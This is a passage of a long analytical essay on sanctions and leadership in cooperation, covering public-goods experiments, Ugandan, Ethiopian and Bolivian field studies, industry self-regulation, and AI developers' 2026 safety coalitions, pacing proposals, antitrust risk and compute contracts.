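The ability to take power back may matter more than choosing the right leader at the start. Hoeft and Mill cite work by Castillo and Hamman in which democratically appointed punishers also contributed too little. In Trento, giving power to the highest contributor worked only if she had to earn it again every round. Gross and colleagues let members choose whom to empower and change their minds each round, while members of the comparison groups, whose transfers were copied from these groups, could do neither. Their experiment therefore can't separate the effect of choosing a leader from the effect of being able to replace her.

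Giving a leader only as much power as deterrence requires also helps. In Hoeft and Mill's experiment, when followers could not see individual contributions, punishers with 120 tokens did not get significantly higher contributions from them than punishers with 30, but abuse grew faster among those with 120. Ozono and colleagues expect that stronger fines in their experiment would have tempted more leaders to ignore the pot and just extract payments.

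Rules about whom a leader may fine can prevent some abuses entirely. Van der Heijden and colleagues describe an experiment by Vyrastekova and van Soest in which an officer could fine people only for taking too much of a shared resource. The officer kept the fines, so he had a reason to monitor people but could not profit from punishing those who obeyed the rules. Overuse fell substantially. This safeguard depends on accurate information, because a false report would allow the officer to fine an innocent person.

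Leaders also need a reason to care about the group's results, but a large stake can tempt them to take too much. The Tilburg leaders lost their restraint as the last round approached, so giving a leader a fixed term with no consequences afterwards is risky. Followers have more control over the leader if they can leave or withdraw their support at any time. In the Maastricht groups, members saw what everyone contributed and could withdraw their power in any round, yet cooperation declined in more than a third of them.

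## Field experiments with farmers and forest users

Most laboratory groups consist of students who don't know one another and won't meet their leader again. People who sell crops or manage a forest together know their leaders and have often dealt with free riders for years. Experimenters have therefore run similar games in villages in Uganda, Ethiopia and Bolivia. Leaders in Uganda and Ethiopia could punish people but not exclude them, and leaders in Bolivia could only set an example.

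### Ugandan farmers with a monitor

Baldassarri and Grossman first reported their Ugandan experiment in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans* (2011). Grossman's *Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations* (2011) gives a longer account.

The participants belonged to 50 farmer associations, which averaged about 200 members from ten neighbouring villages. An association sells its members' crops in bulk to get a better price than a single farmer could. Local middlemen then raise their prices to compete. They also collect crops at the farm and pay cash, so each member is tempted to sell to them and leave the bulk sale to everyone else. If too many members do this, bulk selling collapses. More than 70% of the members Grossman surveyed said their association forbids such sales and can punish members who make them,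 and over a quarter of those respondents had received a warning or punishment.

Baldassarri and Grossman drew random samples of members who had no leading role in the association. The 1,543 players played six rounds in groups of about ten. Each player received ten coins a round, worth 1,000 shillings or about half a day's wage. The experimenters doubled the pot, so the marginal return was about 0.2.

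In 50 groups, nobody could fine anyone. In the other 97, one member became the monitor after the second round and kept the role until the end. The monitor was chosen by lottery in about half of these groups and elected by secret ballot in the rest. Participants were randomly assigned to the different kinds of group.

Monitors received ten coins a round but could neither contribute to the pot nor share in it. They could spend one coin to take three from a contributor. Assistants displayed the contributions in order of size, without names, so monitors chose which amounts to fine without knowing who had contributed them. Everyone knew who the monitor was and saw which amounts the monitor fined.

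These fines were weak, because a member gained eight coins by keeping all ten and the monitor could take back only three. Even if a fine were certain, a selfish member would contribute no more than 3.75 coins to avoid it.

| Kind of group | Average contribution, rounds 1–2 (shillings) | Round 3 | Average, rounds 3–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 418 | 399 | 415 |
| Monitor chosen by lot | 439 | 466 | 478 |
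| Elected monitor | 447 | 507 | 521 |

Ugandan farmers contributed 42% of their endowment in groups without a monitor, 48% when a monitor who could fine them was chosen by lot, and 52% when the monitor was elected. The groups with monitors had been slightly more generous from the start, and adjusting for this reduces the gains to about 4 and 8 percentage points. These gains are modest compared with those in Aachen and Nottingham, where groups with a single punisher contributed about 12 points more than groups without fines. Contributions in the Ugandan groups without a monitor did not decline as they usually do, although six rounds may be too few to see a decline.

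The monitors fined about two people a round, even though fining cost them money and they gained nothing when others contributed more. Based on the averages, contributors earned roughly 1,415 shillings a round without a monitor, 1,419 with one chosen by lot and 1,459 with an elected one. Monitors chosen by lot therefore increased contributions but barely increased contributors' earnings.

### What the election added

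Elected monitors had the same power as monitors chosen by lot and fined about as many people, but members contributed more under elected monitors. Grossman estimates the difference at about 4% of the endowment, after adjusting for contributions in the first two rounds. The estimate is statistically significant but imprecise, and the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 8%. Grossman and Baldassarri (2012), in *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, also conclude that the effect of a central authority depends on the political process behind it.

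Grossman attributes the difference to legitimacy, meaning that people feel obliged to follow an authority and accept its right to govern. Part of the evidence is that the difference appeared in round 3, before any monitor had fined anyone. Contributions rose from the previous round by 44 shillings in groups with a monitor chosen by lot and by 75 shillings in groups with an elected one.

Members also reacted more strongly to fines from an elected monitor. Just after paying a fine, a member raised their next contribution by about 118 shillings more than other members did if the monitor was elected, and by about 57 shillings more if the monitor was chosen by lot.

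The reaction to fines is weaker evidence than it appears because monitors mostly fined the lowest contributors, and people who give unusually little in one round tend to give more in the next even without a fine. Grossman's regression does not control for what the member gave in the round that led to the fine. Contributions were generally higher under elected monitors, so a low contributor there was probably further below their usual level, which could explain some of the larger increase after fines from elected monitors.

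Voters may have chosen better monitors, but Grossman found no sign that the traits they favoured affected what others contributed. They favoured men and people who were wealthier, better educated and born in the village. The elected monitors hadn't been especially generous before the election either, giving 3.5 coins on average in the second round, compared with 5.0 for the monitors chosen by lot.

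The possibility that members expected elected monitors to be stricter is harder to rule out. Grossman compared elected and lottery-chosen monitors by matching rounds in which they faced similar sets of contributions. In round 3, the lowest contribution that escaped a fine averaged 4.0 coins under elected monitors and 2.9 under the others, although the gap had disappeared by round 6. If members foresaw the stricter fining in round 3, they had a reason to give more then, even if they felt no obligation to the monitor.

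Legitimacy is still a plausible explanation, because consent seems to matter in the laboratory too. *Punishment*, a 2019 review, cites many experiments in which punishment promoted cooperation better when the group had to agree on it.

Letting a group choose its own rules can also fail. *The Hard Problem of Cooperation* (Eriksson and Strimling, 2012) reports an experiment in which groups of uncooperative people reached high contributions under a fixed system of rules, monitoring and heavy punishments. Similar groups failed when they had to develop the system by voting. The Ugandan farmers could choose who would fine them, but they couldn't vote to reduce or abolish the fines.

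### Legitimacy in the farmers' own associations

Grossman also looked for a link between legitimacy and where farmers sold their coffee. He had no direct measure of legitimacy, so he used signs such as whether farmers received receipts and whether they knew how the association had chosen its manager. Farmers who knew how the manager was chosen were about 12 percentage points more likely to have sold coffee through the association in the past season, and those who received receipts were about 13 points more likely.

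These are correlations, and causation could easily run the other way. A farmer who sells through the association has more chances to get a receipt and more reason to find out how it chose its manager.

Contributions in the game were linked to real behaviour in one kind of group. In groups with an elected monitor, farmers who sold through their association contributed significantly more than those who sold only to middlemen. Grossman did not find this link in the other two kinds of group, and he suggests that the election prompted farmers to act as they do in their own associations. But he analysed each kind of group separately, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

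The evidence on how elections affect real managers is better. When the associations were new, project staff advised some to choose a manager by a vote of all members and others to let the board decide, and almost all followed the advice. Grossman argues that the advice depended on the preferences of individual staff members and had little to do with the associations themselves, so the choice was close to random. Associations with direct elections were more likely to use auditors, hold regular selections and give members receipts. Their managers were no more or less able than appointed ones. If Grossman is right about the advice, elections made managers easier to hold to account without making them less competent.

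### Leaders of Ethiopian forest groups

The Ugandan monitors held their position only during a game. In *Leader Punishment and Cooperation in Groups*, Kosfeld and Rustagi (2015) studied the leaders of real groups of forest users in Ethiopia. These groups face a problem similar to the farmers', because each member can gain by taking more from the forest or by leaving others to protect it.

In the experiment, group members played a social dilemma game, and their leader could punish them as a third party who did not contribute. All the leaders faced an identical environment, so differences in how they punished reflect the leaders themselves. In Uganda, by contrast, some monitors faced more free riding than others.

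Some leaders emphasised equality and efficiency when they punished, while antisocial leaders punished indiscriminately. Equality and efficiency can justify different punishments. If two members both contribute nothing, neither has taken advantage of the other, so a leader who cares only about equality has no reason to punish them. A leader who also cares about efficiency does have a reason, because both members could have been better off if they had both contributed.

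Groups whose leaders emphasised equality and efficiency also had relatively good forest outcomes, while groups with antisocial leaders had relatively poor ones. This link between behaviour in a short game and the state of the forests is impressive, because forests change slowly and participants could hardly have altered them to please the experimenters.

But Kosfeld and Rustagi did not assign leaders to groups, so they could not show that the leaders caused the difference. Cooperative groups may choose fairer leaders, and years of conflict over a forest may make a leader harsher. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld found in 2010 that Ethiopian groups with more conditional cooperators managed their forests better, so the members matter too. A stronger test would follow groups whose leader changed for reasons unrelated to the forest, such as a sudden illness.

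If the leaders did cause part of the difference, the average effect of giving someone the power to punish is a poor guide to how a particular leader will use it. The uneven results of the single punishers in Nottingham suggest the same.

### Village presidents who gave first

Jack and Recalde (2013), in *Local leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods*, tested whether real leaders can raise contributions without any power to punish. They held meetings in 52 rural Bolivian communities, each with an elected president. The 580 participants earned 35 bolivianos for answering a survey, most of a day's farm wage, and could give any part of it towards environmental books for the local school. Every 10 bolivianos bought one book.

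Each meeting split into two groups of four to six people. In some groups, everyone gave privately. In others, a randomly chosen member or the president gave first and announced the amount, and the rest then gave privately, knowing that nobody, including the president, would find out what they gave. Each community used two of these three arrangements, chosen at random.

Groups whose members gave privately raised about 43 bolivianos on average. Groups in which the president gave first raised about 9 more, although the difference is only marginally significant. Groups with a randomly chosen leader raised no more than groups without a leader.

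Most of the extra money seems to have come from the presidents themselves. When they led, they gave about 6 bolivianos more than people who gave privately, two-thirds of the 9-boliviano gain. Randomly chosen leaders gave only about 1.6 more, which could be due to chance. Presidents do not seem unusually generous when they give privately, but Jack and Recalde observed only eight doing so.

Followers responded to how much the president gave. Without a leader, 38% of people gave at least 10 bolivianos. This share was about 15 percentage points higher when the president gave at least 10 and about 19 points lower when the president gave less. It was about 12 points higher when a randomly chosen leader gave at least 10. Jack and Recalde could not establish that followers responded more to presidents than to other leaders. They also did not control what leaders gave, so these comparisons are less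 reliable than those between the randomly assigned arrangements.

People may have followed randomly chosen leaders partly because they took a generous gift as a sign that the books were good. Half the participants had looked through the books before deciding, and a generous gift from a randomly chosen leader mainly influenced those who had not. A generous gift from a president had a similar effect on both groups, so people may have followed presidents for other reasons, such as the president's status or a wish to return the generosity.

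In six communities, the president did not take part as planned, but correcting for this makes most of the results slightly stronger.

Randomly chosen leaders did worse here than in the laboratory, where Eisenkopf and Kölpin found an average gain of 13 points. But the Bolivians made only one decision, while laboratory groups usually play repeatedly and can see whether others follow. The experiment suggests that leading by example works better when the leader has standing in the community, largely because such leaders give more when others are watching.

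### From villages to large organisations

The Ugandan associations are much bigger than any laboratory group, and many of their leaders try to detect and punish members who sell to middlemen. This shows that people rely on central punishment in organisations of a few hundred. But the experiment tested such punishment in groups of about ten, where everyone could see the contributions, and nobody has randomly varied which of the associations' real managers have these powers.

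The associations also show why exclusion might work poorly outside the laboratory. Suppose middlemen would pay 80 shillings for a quantity of coffee if there were no association, but pay 105 to compete with an association that gets its members 110. An expelled farmer would lose only 5 shillings and would still get 25 more than without the association. These prices are invented, but middlemen do raise their offers to compete. A safety coalition of AI developers would have the same problem if its benefits, such as greater public trust in AI, also reached developers outside it.

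An elected monitor's legitimacy may matter less to companies than to farmers. A farmer who feels obliged to an elected monitor can act on that feeling with her own coins. Managers may feel a similar obligation, but they also answer to owners and investors who took no part in choosing the monitor. Electing the monitor had only a small effect even among farmers from neighbouring villages, with only a few coins at stake.

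Another difference is that the Ugandan monitors gained nothing from a fine, while a company acting as safety leader would be punishing its competitors, who would have good reason to doubt its motives. An independent inspector chosen jointly by the developers would be much closer to what Baldassarri and Grossman tested.

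## The record of industry coalitions, and whether AI developers could expel a member

Rival companies sometimes promise to be more careful than the law requires, usually after an accident has damaged their whole industry's reputation. Each company can then gain by leaving the effort to the others. Two American industries have made such promises for decades. Chemical companies set up Responsible Care, a programme that for years had no real penalty for members that fell short. Nuclear operators set up an institute backed by insurers and a regulator.

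### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, later launched Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as pollution prevention and emergency planning. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, dates the programme to 1989 and describes it as a response to the public's poor opinion of the industry.

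All members of the association had to adopt the codes, but at first they judged their own progress, and the association did not expel those that made little. Companies could also do well outside the association. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes in several industries, notes that non-members still get many of the benefits of an association's work, such as its lobbying.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. Facilities have to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the US government. King and Lenox weighted these releases by toxicity and compared each facility's releases with those expected for its size and branch of the industry.

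The industry became cleaner over this period, but members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox conclude that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, and those that did may have had other reasons to improve slowly, so the comparison doesn't prove that the programme made its members worse. In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme.

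The same two economists found that Responsible Care did reduce accidents, by more than half. One explanation is that an accident damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. If so, a voluntary programme can help companies do what is already in their interest, but has trouble getting them to give up profit for the benefit of others. An AI developer likewise has its own reasons to protect its models from theft, but fewer to delay a profitable release.

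The best evidence on expulsion comes from Lenox and Nash (2003), who compared Responsible Care with programmes in three other industries. Responsible Care attracted companies that polluted relatively heavily, perhaps because they had the most to gain from a better image. The forest and paper industry's programme, whose association did expel companies that failed to comply, attracted relatively clean ones. With only four programmes, many other differences could explain the pattern, but it suggests that the threat of expulsion may affect who joins as well as how members behave.

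The chemical industry eventually changed its rules. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative answered King and Lenox's research by citing a new management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification. King has since argued, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. He also thinks they need clear and impartial compliance checks, often by third parties.

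### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees tells its early history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

INPO relies on peer review. Roughly every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies spends a couple of weeks at a plant, watches people work and reports the problems it finds to the company's top managers. INPO also grades each plant. The grades are not published, but the industry's chief executives learn them at a private annual meeting, which embarrasses those whose plants did badly.

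INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, for years, but the embarrassment had little effect. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner, Philadelphia Electric, that its senior management and corporate culture were at fault. The company's chairman and president left in 1988, and the plant began to restart in 1989.

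INPO found the problem long before the shutdown but could not make the company fix it. Its criticism became much more powerful once the company needed the regulator's permission to reopen. Rees thinks INPO depends on the regulator in general, because operators know the regulator may act if they ignore their peers.

Operators also face a penalty through their mutual insurance company, which bases premiums partly on INPO's grades and requires the companies it insures to belong to INPO. The regulator requires operators to hold more than a billion dollars of insurance for cleaning up after an accident. Expulsion from INPO could therefore threaten a company's ability to run its plants, whereas a chemical company that left its trade association could keep making chemicals.

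American nuclear plants became much safer and more reliable in the decades after 1979, but it is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. Every US operator belongs to it, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the regulator tightened its own rules over the same period. INPO's task was also easier than an AI coalition's would be, because most nuclear operators in the 1980s sold electricity in separate regions and lost little by helping one another. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers.

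### Climate clubs

Countries that want to limit climate change have no regulator above them, and they can't exclude other countries from the benefits. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed a club whose members would each adopt an agreed minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from countries outside it.

Nordhaus tested the idea in an economic model that divides the world into 15 regions. Without a penalty on outsiders, the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little. Small tariffs on outsiders were enough to hold together a large coalition that made substantial cuts. But at a carbon price of $100 a tonne, many regions stayed out even when they faced a 10% tariff.

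The tariff works in the model partly because a country that imposes it can gain some revenue and better terms of trade, so it has little reason to spare an outsider. Laboratory leaders who had to pay for each fine had more reason to hold back. But countries outside the club might retaliate with tariffs of their own, and Nordhaus recognised that international trade law would have to change to permit the penalty. The result comes from a simulation, and nobody has yet tried such a club on a large scale.

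### The Frontier Model Forum

The closest AI equivalent of these associations is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In mid-2025, the Forum's *Membership* page listed these six companies, but not Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceXAI) or any Chinese developer.

To join the Forum, a company has to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum also looks for a proven commitment to safety and security and a willingness to contribute to its work. Its criteria, which it describes as high-level, leave a lot of room for judgement. For example, a company can be committed to safety and still disagree with its rivals about how long to test a model before release.

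In return, members take part in the Forum's three main activities: identifying best practices, supporting safety research and sharing information. In 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. This information is probably the most valuable thing the Forum could withhold from a company, since it publishes much of its work on best practices.

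These criteria concern admission. It is less clear whether the Forum could expel a member, and on what grounds. Non-profits with corporate members commonly have some procedure for ending a membership, but having one does not make it credible that the Forum would expel Google or OpenAI for releasing a model too soon. Members are unlikely to change their plans because of a threat they have never heard anyone make.

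In September 2026, six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) adds that the signatories left open the possibility of making it law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

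That is close to how Responsible Care began. The promised audits would improve on pure self-assessment, at least if the auditors are independent and somebody acts on their findings. The prospect of legislation might also give the companies a reason to keep their word, as the regulator did for nuclear operators, but only if they believe Congress would respond to failure.

### The pacing proposals of late 2026

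In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the alignment of its models, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

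This is almost exactly what leading by example means in the laboratory experiments. The immediate benefit to everyone else may be small, because a delay at one company does not slow its rivals. Most of its value would therefore have to come from making Anthropic's own model safer or from persuading others to do something similar.

Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* why he expects others to follow. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

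This would give rivals a selfish reason to follow, which a leader's example in the laboratory experiments does not. But it works best for practices that are popular with researchers and cheap to copy, and a long delay would be expensive and might not be popular. The claim also rests on Amodei's experience at a company that benefits from the reputation he describes, so evidence from the rival companies about why they changed would be useful.

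In addition to relying on example, Amodei outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and rules for the pace of frontier development as a whole. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through each part in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's announcement. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) explains that these limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows, and that developers would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each one.

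A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the measure for a limit, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means a better model. It is also a single number that developers already calculate, which makes it attractive.

But developers could comply with a limit on perplexity alone and still build much more capable models. They could do this by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn from rewards.

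If developers could game a measure, any penalty based on it would also be weaker. In Fischer and colleagues' experiment, a single punisher sustained less cooperation when reports of people's contributions contained random errors. A developer that games a measure introduces errors in its own favour, which are worse than random ones. Even an imperfect shared measure could be a useful start, because rivals must agree on what counts as moving too fast before they can punish each other for it.

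Neither company has publicly offered to penalize the other, or anyone else, for refusing to cooperate. Amodei's legislation could carry penalties, but a government would impose them. OpenAI asks every leading developer to commit to keeping people in control, and so relies on agreement. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls on China, which restrict access to advanced chips. Those controls are a power to exclude, but they belong to a government and could not be used against an American rival.

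### The antitrust risk

Competition law is one reason for developers to be cautious about expelling a member. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include an agreement among competitors to shut out another company, known as a group boycott. A company that wins such a case can recover three times its losses.

Expelling a member is not automatically illegal. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a purchasing cooperative had expelled an office-supply retailer. The US Supreme Court said that judges should normally weigh the good and bad effects of such an expulsion. Judges could condemn it without a full inquiry only in narrower circumstances, such as when the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something companies needed to compete.

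A safety coalition can expel a company with little legal risk if membership is worth little, but the company will hardly mind. Expulsion is a serious threat to a developer that cannot compete without the coalition's help, but carrying it out then brings much greater legal risk.

A good motive does not solve that problem. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. In 1961 the Court allowed a maker of gas burners to sue an association that had denied its product a seal of approval. The manufacturer alleged that the tests were not objective and that gas companies refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. Safety standards can be worth having, but rivals who write them can also use them against each other.

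European law is broadly similar. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, except those that bring enough benefits to consumers and restrict competition no more than necessary. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examined 14 ways AI developers might cooperate and concluded that several could break this rule. They more broadly aim to reconcile safety cooperation with competition law, and using the exception is an obvious first option.

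Two European cases suggest which agreements between AI developers competition law might allow. In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement in which manufacturers stopped making their least energy-efficient washing machines, because lower electricity bills and less pollution outweighed the loss of choice. In 2021 it fined carmakers 875 million euros for agreeing not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. An agreement to withhold unsafe models looks more like the first case, while an agreement to slow all progress, including on safety, would be much harder to defend.

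American developers already face a lawsuit of this kind. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs claim the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) identifies the case as *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on 18 September. These are allegations, and unilateral decisions such as Anthropic's six-week delay carry much less legal risk than a joint agreement. But if merely talking about a slowdown can lead to a lawsuit, expelling a rival for refusing to slow down would surely lead to one too.

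### Attempts to get an exemption

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by the companies to protect themselves from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), critics outside government, call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

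Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators at one point secured a narrower exemption in the annual defence bill. No exemption for a coordinated slowdown appears to have become law by early December 2026.

Many lawyers think AI developers don't need an antitrust exemption to cooperate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of competition experts, and the most common answer was that existing law is adequate but guidance from the authorities would help. For instance, the Department of Justice can review a plan and say in advance whether it intends to challenge it. But one expert warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that developers have more room to work together than the debate suggests.

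The most promising route is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a US law discussed by the Mercatus Center that favours joint research ventures between competitors. Courts must weigh a venture's benefits, and members that notify the authorities face ordinary damages instead of triple damages. This could protect a joint project on safety testing. But the law generally does not protect terms that restrict members' research outside the venture, as a shared speed limit on AI development would.

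The legal risk therefore depends on what the developers want to do. They can probably study dangers together and share warnings. A joint slowdown is riskier, and a joint slowdown with a penalty for refusing is riskier still. An article in Lawfare argues that fear of investigation may discourage even useful safety work, so clearer guidance would be valuable even if no one wants to expel a rival.

### What an expelled developer would lose

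Even a legal expulsion would have to meet the five conditions for a sanction to work. The hardest for AI developers to meet is that the leader must be able to withhold the benefit. The greatest benefit of restraint is a lower risk of catastrophe, and nobody can withhold that from a reckless company. A coalition can withhold only club goods, such as shared threat information or joint research.

The public goods game gives a rough idea of how much a coalition would have to withhold. Let φ be the share of the others' contributions that still benefits an outsider, compared with what a member would receive. If everyone inside contributes fully, each of the n members earns αne. A permanent outsider keeps the endowment e and receives φα(n − 1)e. Membership is the better choice only if

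φ < (αn − 1) / (α(n − 1)).

With α = 0.4 and four players, less than half of the benefit can reach an expelled member. With six players, the limit rises to 70%, so the coalition would still have to withhold at least 30%. If most of what a safety coalition produces is a safer world, it will withhold far less than that, because an expelled member also benefits from a safer world.

The actual sums would matter more than this simple model. Suppose a six-week delay costs a developer $1 billion and shared threat information saves it $50 million a year. The developer would have to go without the information for 20 years to lose as much as it saved by refusing one delay. These figures are invented, but threat information would have to be extraordinarily valuable to change the conclusion, especially as governments and security companies would warn a developer about many of the most serious threats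 anyway.

Even the supply of this club good depends partly on the law. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. In early November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that these protections would expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renewed them. If they lapse, companies may share less, and a coalition would have less to withhold.

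A safety leader might also hesitate to use the threat. In the Jena experiment, the leader lost nothing by excluding someone who contributed nothing. Excluding a reckless AI developer from safety information could make it more dangerous to everyone, because a developer that no longer receives warnings is more likely to let criminals steal or misuse its models. It would also probably be wrong to withhold an urgent warning merely to punish a company for moving too fast.

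But a company may welcome a rival's expulsion whether or not the rival has done anything wrong, so other members would have good reason to distrust its accusations. Evaluators working inside each company could help by providing independent evidence, and Anthropic has already let some in. They are a promising way to make each company's conduct visible to the others, if they can report unfavorable findings and the other developers admit them too.

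An expelled developer could also form another coalition, hire people with the first coalition's knowledge, or sue. A coalition of only about six members would be much less able to set standards for the industry after losing even one major developer. The remaining members would then be restraining themselves while a strong competitor did not, and some might leave as well.

Expulsion would be more effective if other institutions attached consequences to it, as they did for INPO. Insurers could charge much more to cover a developer that had failed an independent review. A government could refuse to buy its models, or require it to pass the review before operating above some level of capability. A legal requirement would also avoid much of the antitrust problem, because competitors would no longer decide whether to shut a company out.

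## Access to compute and models as a power to exclude

An AI developer needs large amounts of computing power (compute) to train and run models, but it can manage without its trade association. Cutting off a rival's compute would therefore be a much stronger threat than expelling it from a coalition. But a safety leader such as Anthropic buys most of its compute from its rivals, so they, rather than Anthropic, could make that threat. Anthropic controls access to its own models and has refused it to several companies, but its strongest rivals have good models of their own.

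### Where suppliers can refuse

Compute passes through several companies before it reaches a developer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Companies such as Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, uses ASML's machines to manufacture nearly all the leading ones. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres and rent them to developers.

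Any of these companies could refuse a customer, but those high up the chain would find it hard to single out one developer. ASML deals with chip manufacturers, and TSMC mostly with chip designers. If Nvidia refused to sell to a developer, the developer could still rent Nvidia's chips from a cloud company. A cloud company can single out a developer much more easily because it deals with the developer directly and keeps control of the machines.

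Several cloud companies compete with the developers they supply. Google designs chips, rents them out and develops its own models. Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX also rent out compute and develop models. Anthropic and OpenAI are mainly customers. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue (the direct cost of providing its products) in 2025 went to Microsoft, which also owns part of OpenAI.

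### Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic disclosed its largest compute contracts in October 2026, when it applied to list its shares. Most of the figures below come from 每经网's *Anthropic披露巨额算力采购承诺* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The Google figure comes from Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), which reports a slightly higher figure from Anthropic's amended filing.

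| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment ($ billion) | Runs until | Develops competing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least 121.3 | 2033 | Yes |
| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | 2029 | Yes |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | 2036 | Yes |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | 2033 | Yes |
| Nscale | Up to 44.6 | 2033 | No |
| Lambda | About 41.3 | 2034 | No |

About 80% of this money would go to companies that develop competing models. The share falls to about 60% if we add the roughly $161 billion of equipment that Anthropic plans to lease from Broadcom, which is not a competitor. But Anthropic will use that equipment to run chips based on Google's designs.

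Anthropic warns investors that Google, Amazon and Microsoft could put their own compute needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). They could also learn things about Anthropic's business that would help them compete with it. But all three have invested in Anthropic and use its models, so they would lose something by harming it.

Anthropic has to pay these three companies at least $276 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, so it can't pressure them by threatening to take this business elsewhere. But long contracts normally bind the supplier too, so a cloud company that cut Anthropic off mid-contract would presumably be in breach unless Anthropic had defaulted. The threat of exclusion is therefore strongest when a contract is about to end or when Anthropic needs more compute than it has already bought.

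### SpaceX's right to cancel

SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company, could use its power to exclude much sooner. Anthropic was badly short of compute, so it turned to SpaceX in May 2026. The company had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage were growing at a rate of 80-fold a year, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' accounts of the agreements in their official filings. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. After initial periods ending in January and March 2027, either company can cancel with 90 days' notice.

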